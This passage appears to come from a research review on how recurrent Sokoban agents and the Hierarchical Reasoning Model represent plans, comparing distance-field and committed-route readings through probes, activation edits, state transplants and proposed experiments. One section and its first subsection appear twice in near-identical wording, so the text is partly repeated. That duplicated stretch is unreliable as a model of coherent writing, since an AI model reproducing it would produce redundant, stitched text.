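| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors for the agent's path succeeded in about 30 per cent of levels, with standard deviations of more than 30 points across the five vectors, so some arbitrary disturbances of the short route must have worked quite often. But the trained probes did much better on the agent's path in every layer, and the box result in layer 3 is hard to attribute to disturbance.

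However, Bush and colleagues wrote NEVER onto the short way at every move, which may have had the same effect as a row of walls. An agent that stored only distances would also go the long way if the short way looked blocked. When they edited only the directions on the long way, the edits succeeded less often, but the drop was much smaller for boxes than for the agent's path. A stored direction at the start of a box's route therefore has some effect on the route even without the NEVER edit.

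Taufeeque and colleagues, working at the same time, used a more exact edit. It raises the probe's score for the wanted direction to a fixed value and sets the scores for the others to zero. On hard levels, it redirected a box in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The figure rises to 82.5 per cent if a case counts as a success whenever the edit could force at least one of the three alternative directions without obviously ruining the level.

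They also reported that editing the network could lock it into one of two equally good plans. When they pushed it towards a worse plan and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

Their definition of a plan requires that a simple readout, given the hidden state and a future situation, yields the action the agent will take there, and that editing the hidden state changes the action accordingly. A complete direction map would meet both conditions, so the definition doesn't distinguish it from a route. They also looked for a stored value for each plan and for several plans held at the same time, found neither, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans. But they had excluded the first five moves of each episode from their probe data because the plan was still forming, and later work on the same network found plans competing during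 those moves.

### What a path channel means at a square

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network by eye, without training a probe. They labelled 20 as box-movement channels, each tied to one direction. When a box-down channel is active at a square, the agent will later push a box down from that square. Ten agent-movement channels do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 more combine several directions. Together these are the 59 path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight encode the next move, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

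These channels represent a route as a chain of squares. For example, the box-right channel is active at the box's square and the next one, box-down is active at the corner, and so on to the target. No single unit represents the whole route, and a longer route occupies more squares.

The channels also record roughly when a push will happen. Short-term channels cover about the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover pushes about ten to fifty moves ahead. This is useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves into a short-term channel. The content is therefore closer to a coarsely timed route than to a list of squares.

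To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations with a linear regression. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations when the regression used both the present layout and the future moves, and 0.21 when it used only the layout. The future moves clearly matter, but a correlation of 0.66 explains less than half the variance, so these channels also contain something besides the agent's future pushes.

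A second experiment tested how much the network relies on what the channels carry from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would compute in a single move from a blank state. This erases earlier computation but leaves the most recent. On levels of medium difficulty, resetting all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while resetting the 37 others cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also reset a random 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, nearly four times the drop from resetting the 37 others. The network evidently builds on earlier work in the path channels instead of planning afresh for each move. The result would be the same if the channels stored a slowly computed distance field.

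They then edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moves:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, by the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, by the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

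The first two rows show little about planning, because those channels feed the output almost directly and editing them forces the move. The box-movement channels are further from the output. They scored 86.3 ± 2.1 per cent, only slightly better than the probe's 82.5 ± 2.5. Their main advantage is that researchers can follow the weights between them to see how a route forms. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

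### How routes grow and how bad ones disappear

A kernel is a small grid of weights that carries activation from one channel to another and from one square to its neighbours. If box-right is active at a square, a forward kernel also activates it at the square to the right, where the push would take the box. A backward kernel activates box-right at the square to the left, because a push from there would bring the box to the current square. Taufeeque and colleagues found forward and backward kernels for all four directions, along with turning kernels that pass activation from one direction's channel to another's.

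The encoder, the layers that process the input image, produces the first pieces of a route by activating squares leading away from boxes and squares leading into targets. The extension kernels then lengthen these pieces from both ends. The kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route runs straight until something stops it. Walls and targets stop it by contributing negative activation at their own squares, which cancels the activation that would otherwise spread.

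The activation runs in lines, unlike the numbers in flood-fill. It tends to extend toward boxes and targets without spreading in every direction, at least when the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. Squares that are not on these lines may never receive any activation in the path channels.

If a route runs into a dead end, the network must be able to undo it. Taufeeque and colleagues show how it does this in a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backward from the target reaches a junction and continues straight because the straight kernels are stronger. It then hits a wall, turns, and hits another. The second wall produces strong negative activation, which the same extension kernels carry back along the route. As the route weakens at the junction, the other branch becomes active and eventually meets the route that has grown from the box.

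When the researchers changed the negative activation near that second wall to positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They repeated the edit in cases from 512 levels where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

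### How one of two routes wins

Taufeeque and colleagues made a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and the box-down and box-right activations are similar at the box's square. Four ticks later, during the computation for the second move, one direction dominates at that square.

The cause is mutual inhibition between the short-term channels. At each square, every direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. The researchers report average weights of about 0.5 for a direction's effect on itself and about −0.2 for its effect on another. Ignoring everything else in the network, two directions with activations u and v would change as follows:

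u → 0.5u − 0.2v

v → 0.5v − 0.2u

Each update multiplies the difference between the box-down and box-right activations by 0.7 and their sum by 0.3, so the difference grows by a factor of 7/3 relative to the sum. If box-down starts at 0.52 and box-right at 0.48, box-right falls below zero on the fourth update while box-down is still positive. Both also shrink in this simplified version because it omits the input from the encoder and extension kernels, which keeps the stronger activation from dying out.

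If the two routes start out exactly equal, a slight difference in the weights breaks the tie. In this network, box-down strengthens itself more than box-right does, so it wins. Network A from the first section also broke ties with a fixed preference for one direction, but it did so in its output head, which left the tie unresolved in the hidden state. The DRC's preference acts inside the recurrent state and removes the losing route from it.

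The same competition developed within the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four networks trained from other random starting weights also had long-term and short-term path channels and extension kernels, and most of the networks had the pattern of mutual inhibition.

### The value reading and the route reading

In June 2025, the full title of *Interpreting learned search* referred to finding "a transition model and value function". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes path channels and explains how they differ from a Q function. This is a change of emphasis, since the earlier text already used the term "path channels" and described the activations only as analogous to a value function.

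A Q function is a value map with one number for every possible move, like the one inside a value iteration network. On the ring, with a discount of 0.9 and a value of 1 at the goal, the moves right and down from the start both have a Q value of 0.430. An agent can pick either move, but its choice doesn't change the Q value of either one.

Good evidence supports reading the activations as a value function. The path channels have one number for each square and direction, as a Q function does. The direction with the stronger activation prevails, which resembles choosing the action with the highest value. Negative activation travels back from a dead end to the junction where the route went wrong, much as low values propagate backward in value iteration. Other parts of the network can also strengthen or weaken a route by adding to its activation or subtracting from it.

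Ties are a problem for reading the activations as a value function. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a level with two equally good routes. In the intact network, one route disappeared, and the activation for its first push ended up low even though that push was as good as the other. When they removed the inhibition by setting the kernels between box-down and box-right to zero, both routes stayed active together. A Q function would assign equal values to the two first pushes throughout, so the network resembles one more closely without the inhibition.

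The route reading explains both outcomes. The extension kernels produce candidate routes, and inhibition selects one and deletes the other. Removing the inhibitory kernels leaves both candidates in place because nothing selects between them.

The second experiment used a level with two routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7. The researchers wrote both routes into the network's starting state, leaving out the last two squares of each, then let it run. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation because of the kernels for straight extension, and the inhibition removed the shorter one. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the shorter one won.

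If the activations were discounted values, the shorter route should have won both times. At γ = 0.9, a target 7 steps away is worth 0.48 and one 13 steps away 0.25. The training reward also favours the shorter route, since each extra step reduces it by 0.1. If the network were doing value iteration, a wrong starting state wouldn't explain the result either, because repeated sweeps would correct the initial values. Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that the value in the path channels doesn't capture plan length. The network usually finds the shorter route because activation spreads one square per convolution, so a shorter route is normally complete first.

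This evidence comes from a single level with a starting state that the researchers wrote by hand. In an ordinary game, the network would have finished the shorter route long before the longer one came within two squares of the target. The experiment therefore shows how the network selects a route but does not measure how often it chooses badly. Like the hand-built spacetime attractor, the network can keep a longer route that is already closer to completion.

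In levels much larger than those in training, the activation in the path channels weakens as a route gets longer. This seems to be a limit on the network's range rather than evidence for the value reading, although discounted value also falls with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the activation travelled further and the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before. If the network used the fading to measure distance, there would be no particular reason for reducing it to help.

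The network computes a value estimate because it was trained to output expected future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the network derives its value estimate from the route.

"Value" is therefore a reasonable name for the role an activation's strength plays in the competition, but it is a misleading description of what the activations encode. They don't rank routes by length or keep both routes when two are tied, as a value map would be expected to.

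### Before and after the competition

The drawing below shows an idealised version of the tie for a box in the top left corner of an open patch of floor, with the target T at the bottom right. Arrows mark active directions, dots mark squares with no active direction, and + marks squares where right and down are both active. The patch is part of a larger room, so the agent can get behind the box.

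```
before           after
+ → → ↓          ↓ . . .
↓ . . ↓          ↓ . . .
↓ . . ↓          ↓ . . .
→ → → T          → → → T
```

Before the competition, the route set is the nearest of the four contents, because both routes are present and the network hasn't selected one. The match isn't exact. On open floor, this box has 20 shortest routes and the route set includes all sixteen squares of the patch, but the network's bias toward straight lines would favour the two routes with a single turn. The network's candidates can also include routes that a true route set would exclude, such as the 13-step route or one that leads into a dead end.

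The early state also partly resembles a direction map. A piece of route that has grown backward from a target gives a correct direction at each of its squares, even though no box is there yet, so a box placed on one of those squares could follow the arrows to the target. But such pieces cover only a few lines of squares, and the + in the corner gives two directions where a direction map must have one.

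After the competition, the state is best described as a committed route, with the coarse timing described above. It meets the first and third conditions for commitment from the second section, because it selects one side of a tie and editing the selection changes what the agent does. There is some evidence against the second condition, that the choice survives irrelevant changes. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for no reason they could connect to the best plan. They don't say whether this can also happen once a route has won, or only while the candidates are still competing.

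The description applies to one box at a time and to the short-term channels. The inhibition does not affect the long-term channels, so they can keep a different direction for the same square. If a recording of all the path channels shows two directions at a square, they may therefore belong to plans for two boxes rather than to competing plans for one.

### What nobody has tested off the route

Whether the settled state contains only the route depends on what it encodes at squares off the route, and none of the three papers reports a start-swap test for either a box or the agent.

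Some experiments come close to showing whether the activations encode a value function or a route. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the routes later vanished. The routes therefore don't depend on the agent's presence, but every box was still at the start of its route. The wall experiments changed the squares around a route, but the researchers decoded only the route that replaced it.

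*Interpreting learned search* includes informal notes on individual channels. One channel in the second layer seems to respond to all possible paths to targets, and the researchers suspect that it takes part in search during the first moves. Another channel in that layer appears to include alternative paths. A channel in the first layer has a positive field around the target. Any of these channels might hold directions or distances for squares that no box will cross. The descriptions come from looking at pictures, and nobody has compared the channels with a distance field.

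The easiest test would use activations that researchers can already record. For every free square, a solver can compute the best first push for a box placed there and the number of pushes to the target. Researchers could then train a probe to predict these labels at the squares that Bush and colleagues labelled NEVER. The test would need the baselines from the section on probing, especially the same probe on an untrained network. Accurate predictions far from the route would suggest that the network represents a direction map or a distance field as well as the route.

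The start-swap test is harder to run cleanly in Sokoban than in a maze. The picture shows the position of every box and enters all three layers at every tick. If an experimenter moves a box, the encoder immediately starts a new piece of route at the box's new square, and nine layers of computation follow before the next move. The blank-state control is therefore essential. A network starting from a blank state would have the least chance of finding the right push in time on levels with one box, far from the target. The result may also depend on when the experimenter moves the box, because pieces of route that grew backward from the target may still be there in the first few ticks and gone after the competition.

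Bush and colleagues added walls to routes that the network was planning to use, which is half of a paired-block test. The other half would add a wall to the equally good route that the network did not choose, in the same kind of level, and compare how much the path channels change. If only the chosen route remains in the activations, the second wall should have little effect on the short-term channels beyond the square it fills. The encoder will respond to any new wall nearby, so the experimenter should wait a few ticks before measuring.

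A same-maze donor test is also possible, even though the network always breaks a given tie the same way. An experimenter could use the edit from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues to lock one run into the route the network normally doesn't take, stop editing, and check after a few moves that the route persists. Copying that run's hidden state into an unedited run with the boxes and the agent in the same places would then show whether the choice of route transfers with the hidden state. For the same-branch control, the donor would be a run that an edit of similar size had locked into the usual route.

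## Looped reasoning models on mazes: what the HRM results show

In the Sokoban networks, researchers could trace the weights that extend one route and suppress another, but nobody has traced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in that detail. The evidence for a stored route in HRM comes from how its hidden state settles from one move to the next and from what happens when researchers overwrite that state.

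### Two states and a loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, divided the hidden state of their looped model into two parts, z_L and z_H. In the version that solves 30 × 30 mazes, each part has 512 numbers for every cell, or about 460,000 in all. A small Transformer, a network in which every cell can draw information directly from every other, updates each part:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

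z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the picture of the maze. Each segment has six updates, made up of two cycles in which the low-level module f_L runs twice and then the high-level module f_H runs once. At the end of a segment, the output head takes only z_H as input and labels every cell of the maze. The next segment starts from the final z_L and z_H of the previous one. The network can run up to 16 segments, and a learned halting rule determines when it stops.

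Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as doing slow, abstract planning and the low-level module as doing rapid, detailed computation. This was their intent, but the update schedule doesn't guarantee that either module works this way. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), gives a simpler explanation that needs no hierarchy, in which z_H is the current proposed solution and z_L is a working state that helps improve it. If that is right, a drawn route should be in z_H, and any distances that helped find it should be in z_L.

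### An agent that carries its state from move to move

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, turned HRM into an agent that walks through a maze one step at a time. They cut the 512 numbers per cell to 64, which left 541,186 parameters. They also replaced the output head with one that gives a Q value for each of the four directions, and the agent moves in the direction with the highest value. They trained the network using reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.95.

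One environment has four rooms in a square, joined by four doorways. One doorway is closed at any time, and at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the closure moves to a randomly chosen doorway. The other environment is a new maze in every episode, with a fixed lattice of walls, ten more randomly placed walls and five doors. Each door has a 5 per cent chance per step of opening or closing. After training, the agent reached the goal in about 99 per cent of episodes in both environments, and its average episode length was close to the shortest possible, about ten steps.

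Dang and Rawlinson trained two versions of the network. The "carry" version starts each move with the hidden state from the end of the previous move, while the "reset" version starts each move with a random vector. They reasoned that if the hidden state contains a planned path, carrying it over should save computation, and a change to the maze should force the network to revise the path. They measured the mean squared difference between the state after each pass and the state at the end of that move's computation.

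The results matched Dang and Rawlinson's expectations. The state after the first pass was closer to its final value in the carry version. Within that version, it was farther from its final value if a door had just opened or closed. In the random mazes, the carry version also settled faster, whether or not a door had changed. Dang and Rawlinson take this as evidence that the agent builds a representation of the path to the goal and then generates its next action from that representation.

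Their argument assumes that the best next move depends on knowing a viable path to the goal, but a distance field supplies the necessary information about distant parts of the maze without singling out a path. The output head doesn't require a path either, because the first moves of two equally short routes have the same correct Q value.

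## Looped reasoning models on mazes: what the HRM results show

Researchers have traced the weights that extend one route and suppress another in the Sokoban networks, but nobody has analyzed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in that detail. The evidence that HRM stores a route comes from how its hidden state settles from one move to the next and from what happens when researchers overwrite that state.

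### Two states and a loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, divided the hidden state of their looped model into two parts, z_L and z_H. In the version that solves 30 × 30 mazes, each part has 512 numbers for every cell, or about 460,000 in all. A small Transformer, a network in which every cell can draw information directly from every other, updates each part:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

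z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the picture of the maze. Each segment consists of two cycles of three updates. In each cycle, the low-level module f_L runs twice, then the high-level module f_H runs once. At the end of a segment, the output head labels every cell of the maze using only z_H. The next segment starts from the final z_L and z_H of the previous one. The network can run up to 16 segments, and a learned halting rule determines when it stops.

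### The same result from a distance field

Suppose the hidden state were only a distance field on the ring, and each pass performed one sweep. The field doesn't depend on where the agent stands, so after a move in an unchanged maze, the carried field is still correct and needs no sweeps. In the reset version, if every cell starts at 0, then after k sweeps each cell contains the smaller of k and its true distance. The start is eight steps from the goal, so the whole field is correct after eight sweeps. Starting from infinity, as in the first section, also takes eight sweeps.

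Now let a door at (4,2) close. Five cells on the lower route have to change, and the carried field updates them like this:

```
sweep   (1,0)  (2,0)  (3,0)  (4,0)  (4,1)
  0       7      6      5      4      3
  1       7      6      5      4      5
  2       7      6      5      6      5
  3       7      6      7      6      7
  4       7      8      7      8      7
  5       9      8      9      8      9
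  6       9     10      9     10      9
  7       9     10     11     10     11
  8       9     10     11     12     11
  9       9     10     11     12     13
```

After the closure, (4,1) has only one neighbour left, (4,0), which still holds an outdated 4, so (4,1) rises to 5 instead of 13. The outdated cells keep raising one another by two at a time. From the fifth sweep, correct numbers spread down from the start's side, one cell per sweep, and reach (4,1) on the ninth. A field that starts from zeros needs 13 sweeps in this maze, because (4,1) is now 13 steps from the goal.

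Dang and Rawlinson's measure gives the same ordering. The last two rows below show the mean squared difference, over the free cells, between the field after one sweep and the final field.

| | Carried over | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps needed, maze unchanged | 0 | 8 |
| Sweeps needed, door at (4,2) closed | 9 | 13 |
| Difference after one sweep, unchanged | 0 | 14.4 |
| Difference after one sweep, door closed | 12.3 | 43.3 |

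In both mazes, the carried field starts closer to its final value than the reset field and settles sooner, though it starts farther away when the maze has changed than when it hasn't. Dang and Rawlinson report these observations. The reset column rises from 8 to 13 only because closing the door makes some distances longer, since a reset field has no trace of the earlier maze.

The ordering doesn't depend on the ring. With the goal held at 0, a cell d steps from the goal is correct after at most d sweeps, whatever non-negative numbers the other cells start with. Any starting field lies between one of all zeros and one that is infinite outside the goal. A sweep never reverses an inequality between two fields, and both of these bounding fields have the right number in that cell after d sweeps, so the field between them does too. Carrying over the old field therefore never takes more sweeps than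 starting from zeros, provided the goal can still be reached from every cell. For example, if the door at (4,2) opens again, the carried field needs six sweeps and a reset one needs eight.

The committed-route hypothesis also predicts this ordering, since an old route is usually a better starting point than a random vector, and closing a door sometimes makes the old route useless. The result therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis. It may not show that the network has computed anything about the way to the goal, because a hidden state that contained only a slowly updated copy of the picture would also start near its final value if the picture stayed the same and farther away if a door changed.

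In the example, the door that closed was on the lower route. An agent taking the upper route would not have needed to revise a stored path, but the distance field still changed in five cells. Dang and Rawlinson pooled doors that blocked the agent's shortest path with doors that didn't, and they expect this to dilute the effect. Pooling also removed the comparison between the two kinds of door, which could have separated the hypotheses.

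Convergence is also a doubtful sign of planning in HRM because the model's state can settle without a solution or reach one without settling. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found that on hard Sudoku puzzles, the state sometimes settles at a point whose output is wrong and stays there for many segments or permanently. On Sudokus with only a single cell or row left to fill, HRM often found the answer and then left it again, and it remained stable only about 75 per cent of the time. The study used the original HRM rather than HRM-Agent, but Dang and Rawlinson kept the same recurrent design.

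### Clearing and replacing the state on Maze-Hard

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Rodrigues and Kang intervened directly on the released 27-million-parameter HRM. They used Maze-Hard, a set of 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes chosen because even their shortest paths are long (*Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, 2025). They switched off early halting and ran all 16 segments. An output counted as valid if its path joined the start to the goal without crossing a wall or branching, even if it wasn't a shortest path.

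HRM draws most of its paths very early. The share of mazes with a valid path rose from 24.7 per cent at the first recorded step to 88.7 per cent at the next, then levelled off near 93 per cent. Two segments contain twelve module updates of four layers each, or 48 layers. If each layer performed one sweep, information from the goal could have travelled only 48 steps through the maze, while the shortest paths in these mazes have at least 110. So HRM either passes information over longer distances through attention or works on many parts of the maze at once, as dead-end filling does. The sweeps on the ring illustrate what a distance field can explain, but if HRM computes one, it must do so differently.

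Setting z_H to zero at every step lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, from 93.5 to 61 per cent. Doing the same to z_L lowered it by 8.5 points. Zeroing z_H lowered accuracy on the path's cells by only 2.7 points, or about three cells in a path of 115, but this was enough to invalidate about a third of the paths. HRM still drew a valid path in most mazes, so it could often rebuild whatever z_H contained from z_L and the picture of the maze.

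The timing suggests that z_H matters mainly for producing the output. Clearing it only at the last step lowered the score by 38.5 points, while clearing it at any single earlier step lowered the score much less. Clearing z_L at a single step never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points.

Rodrigues and Kang then replaced the states with those from a different maze, using 250 pairs of mazes. A donor z_L lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points at the tested steps from step 4 onward. A donor z_H had little effect until the last step, where it lowered the share by 26 points. They conclude that z_L carries the intermediate representation of the path and z_H becomes important when the network produces its answer. On Sudoku, however, a donor z_H at step 4 reduced cell accuracy by 60.6 points and a donor z_L by only 2.3, so the location of the working solution depends on the task.

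HRM copes well when the contents of z_L are missing but badly when they are wrong. After a swap at step 4, it has eleven segments in which to recover, and it receives the correct picture in all of them. The best networks tested by Bansal and colleagues recovered fully from this kind of swap. HRM evidently relies on z_L for something it doesn't reliably recompute from the picture.

The information in z_L need not be a path, because a donor from another maze changes the walls and distances along with the route. If z_L contained only a distance field, the donor's distances would decrease towards the wrong goal through the wrong corridors, and a path that followed them would run into walls. If it contained only a route, that route would also cross walls in the new maze, so both hypotheses predict a large loss of valid paths. A copy of the donor's floor plan could have the same effect, and linear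 probes recovered the walls from z_L with 100 per cent accuracy. The measure also records only that the output stopped being valid, not whether HRM started to draw the donor's route.

In some transplants, Rodrigues and Kang copied z_H from one step of a run to another step of the same run. These changed the share of valid paths by less than one point. The two states probably encoded the same route, so the result is more useful as a control than as a test. They did not transplant z_H from a run that drew a different, equally short path through the same maze. Maze-Hard has many mazes with tied shortest paths, and noise might make HRM draw different paths through one maze, as it did for TRM.

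### What the probes could and could not find

Linear probes on HRM's last hidden state predicted several properties of its output with around 90 per cent accuracy. Probes on z_H predicted whether the output was a valid path with 95.7 per cent accuracy, and whether it connected the start to the goal with 94.5 per cent accuracy. Probes on z_L predicted the same two properties with 92.1 and 92.3 per cent accuracy.

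These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because HRM drew a valid path in 92.4 per cent of the 1,000 test mazes. Unless Rodrigues and Kang balanced the two classes, a probe that always answered "valid" would be right about that often. The z_L probe does no better than this, and the z_H probe's lead of three points is not much larger than its standard deviation of 2.1 points across five runs. The z_H probe compares more favourably at the first recorded step, where it scored 84.6 per cent. Only about a quarter of outputs were valid then, so always answering "invalid" would score about 75 per cent. But detecting whether an output is valid does not show that the hidden state contains a route or a distance.

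The study included a more relevant target, each cell's distance to the goal divided by the largest distance in the maze. Rodrigues and Kang marked this result as unreliable, so the study has no usable measurement of a distance field. Their reason was that the target was nearly constant in their evaluation data. This is hard to explain, since distances scaled this way range from 0 at the goal to as much as 1 at the farthest cell.

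A cruder probe, which predicted whether a cell lies within five steps of the goal, was 98 per cent accurate. This is also little evidence for a distance field, because at most 61 of the 900 cells can be that close, even on open floor. If the goal were in the middle of a single corridor, only 11 cells would be that close, counting the goal itself, and a probe that always predicted "no" would be 98.8 per cent accurate.

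Probes classified each cell as on or off the stored shortest path with 98.8 per cent accuracy from z_H and 98.9 per cent from z_L. Always answering "no" would score about 87 per cent, so the hidden state does distinguish path cells from others.

For z_H, however, the training objective makes such a result almost inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained HRM to output the whole path after every segment, and the output head labels each cell from z_H, so z_H has to contain the path by the end of each segment, however the network found it. A network could compute a perfect distance field in z_L, trace one path through it in the last update, and still pass this probe every time. The same applies to *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), whose network predicts a complete route through a 39 × 39 maze at each of 50 internal steps. Its attention moves along the path as it does so, but attending to a path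 helps a network list its moves even if the network chose each turn only a moment before.

To check whether HRM uses what the probes find, Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction that each probe reads. For a probe with weights w, scaled to length one, they replaced the activations z with

z − (z · w)w,

which leaves that probe nothing to work with. On mazes this had small effects, comparable to those of removing random directions. This is only weak evidence that HRM makes no use of a route, because the edit removes one direction out of 512 and the same information may be available in others. Probes with hidden layers predicted some path properties from z_L up to 17.4 points better than linear ones, so a single direction clearly doesn't capture everything z_L contains about the path.

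Rodrigues and Kang also tried sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 percentage points, compared with 3.35 for 50 random features. They conclude that HRM's computation is spread widely over its activations. A network could spread either a distance field or a route this way with equal ease.

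### How far a local change spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured the spread directly by adding noise to the activations at one cell of the path in HRM or TRM and recording how much the activations changed at every cell along the path. Their score is the share of the total change that falls on the disturbed cell and the cells one step away. An even spread would give a score of 2.6 per cent, or about three cells in 114.

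Within one cycle, 37.3 per cent of a disturbance to z_H stayed within the three nearest cells in HRM, and 58.0 per cent did in TRM. Each of those three cells in HRM therefore changed about 22 times as much as the average cell farther along the path. Noise in TRM's z_L spread almost evenly, with only 3.2 per cent staying in the nearest cells. A disturbance to TRM's z_H also spread almost evenly by the next cycle, when that share had fallen to 3.9 per cent. In HRM, too, disturbances to z_H reached farther when carried into the next cycle than they did within one cycle. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the high-level state makes local changes and that repeated updates build these into a larger solution, which counts against the informal idea that z_H is simply the global planner.

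This helps in designing interventions, because it shows that an edit to one cell may alter the activations along most of the path within a cycle or two. But it fits both a distance field, where changing a distance near the goal changes the distances of all the cells behind it, and a committed route, where changing one turn can change the rest. The score also covers only cells on the path, where a field and a route are hardest to tell apart. Disturbing a cell on an equally short branch that the network leaves out of its drawn path would be more informative, since a committed route has no entry there to pass the change along.

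### An experiment that would decide the matter for HRM-Agent

HRM-Agent is a better subject than HRM because it never outputs a path. However, its four-room environment is unsuitable because one doorway is always closed, so the rooms form a chain with only one route between any two of them. Opening all four doorways would create a choice, but the agent never encountered that in training. The random mazes can contain loops with all their doors in ordinary positions.

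The experimenter would collect 400 such mazes in which the agent reaches a tie T after at least four moves and the two routes from T don't meet again until the goal. Each route should have one open door, and both doors should be the same number of steps from T. The agent has learned that doors may close, so a route with more doors could have a lower value than an equally long one with fewer. During the test, only the experimenter changes the doors. Half the mazes should be mirror images of the other half.

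The experimenter can get runs that take different routes by starting the carry version from different random vectors and adding a little fresh noise to z_L and z_H before each move. The three tests below all take place two moves before the agent reaches T.

1. **Doors.** In one copy of the run, close the door on the route that the undisturbed agent goes on to take. In another, close the door on the alternative. Compare how far each closure moves the hidden state by the end of that move's computation. In a third copy, close a door in a cell that is farther from the goal than both its neighbours. This changes no other distance and blocks no shortest route, so it shows how much the state moves simply because the picture has changed.
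2. **Donors.** Copy z_L and z_H from a run in the same maze that went the other way, then continue with fresh noise. Donors that went the same way serve as the control.
3. **Start swap.** Keep the hidden state, place the agent on the route it was not going to take, and score its move after one pass. Compare this with the move it makes after one pass from a random vector.

The predictions are as follows.

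| Content of the carried state | Door on the agent's route, compared with the other door | Follows a donor from the other branch | Carried state helps after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance field or value map | same change | about half the time | yes |
| Direction map | slightly larger change | nearly always | yes |
| Route set | same change | about half the time | no |
| Committed route | much larger change | nearly always | no |
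| Field and a separate route | larger change | nearly always | yes |

The results in either of the last two rows would support Dang and Rawlinson's inference. If donors redirected the agent only about half the time, the agent would have no stored choice at that point, and faster convergence would need another explanation. A state that contained only a copy of the picture would give the same results as a route set.

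Two outcomes would leave the question partly open. First, the agent might always take the same route through a given maze, even with as much noise as the experimenter can reasonably add. There would then be no donors, and the experimenter would have to rely on the doors and the start swap. Second, a single pass from a random vector might be enough to find the right move, which is plausible in a maze with only 121 squares. The start swap could then show nothing, and the experimenter would need cells farther from the goal or larger mazes.

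The door test is the easiest to run because it changes only the input. Dang and Rawlinson could try a rough version on ordinary episodes by comparing closures that blocked the agent's route with those that didn't. A difference between the two groups would not be conclusive, because a door on a well-used route lies on the shortest paths from many cells, so closing it also changes more of a distance field. Ruling out that explanation requires a pair of doors on equally short routes, matched for position.
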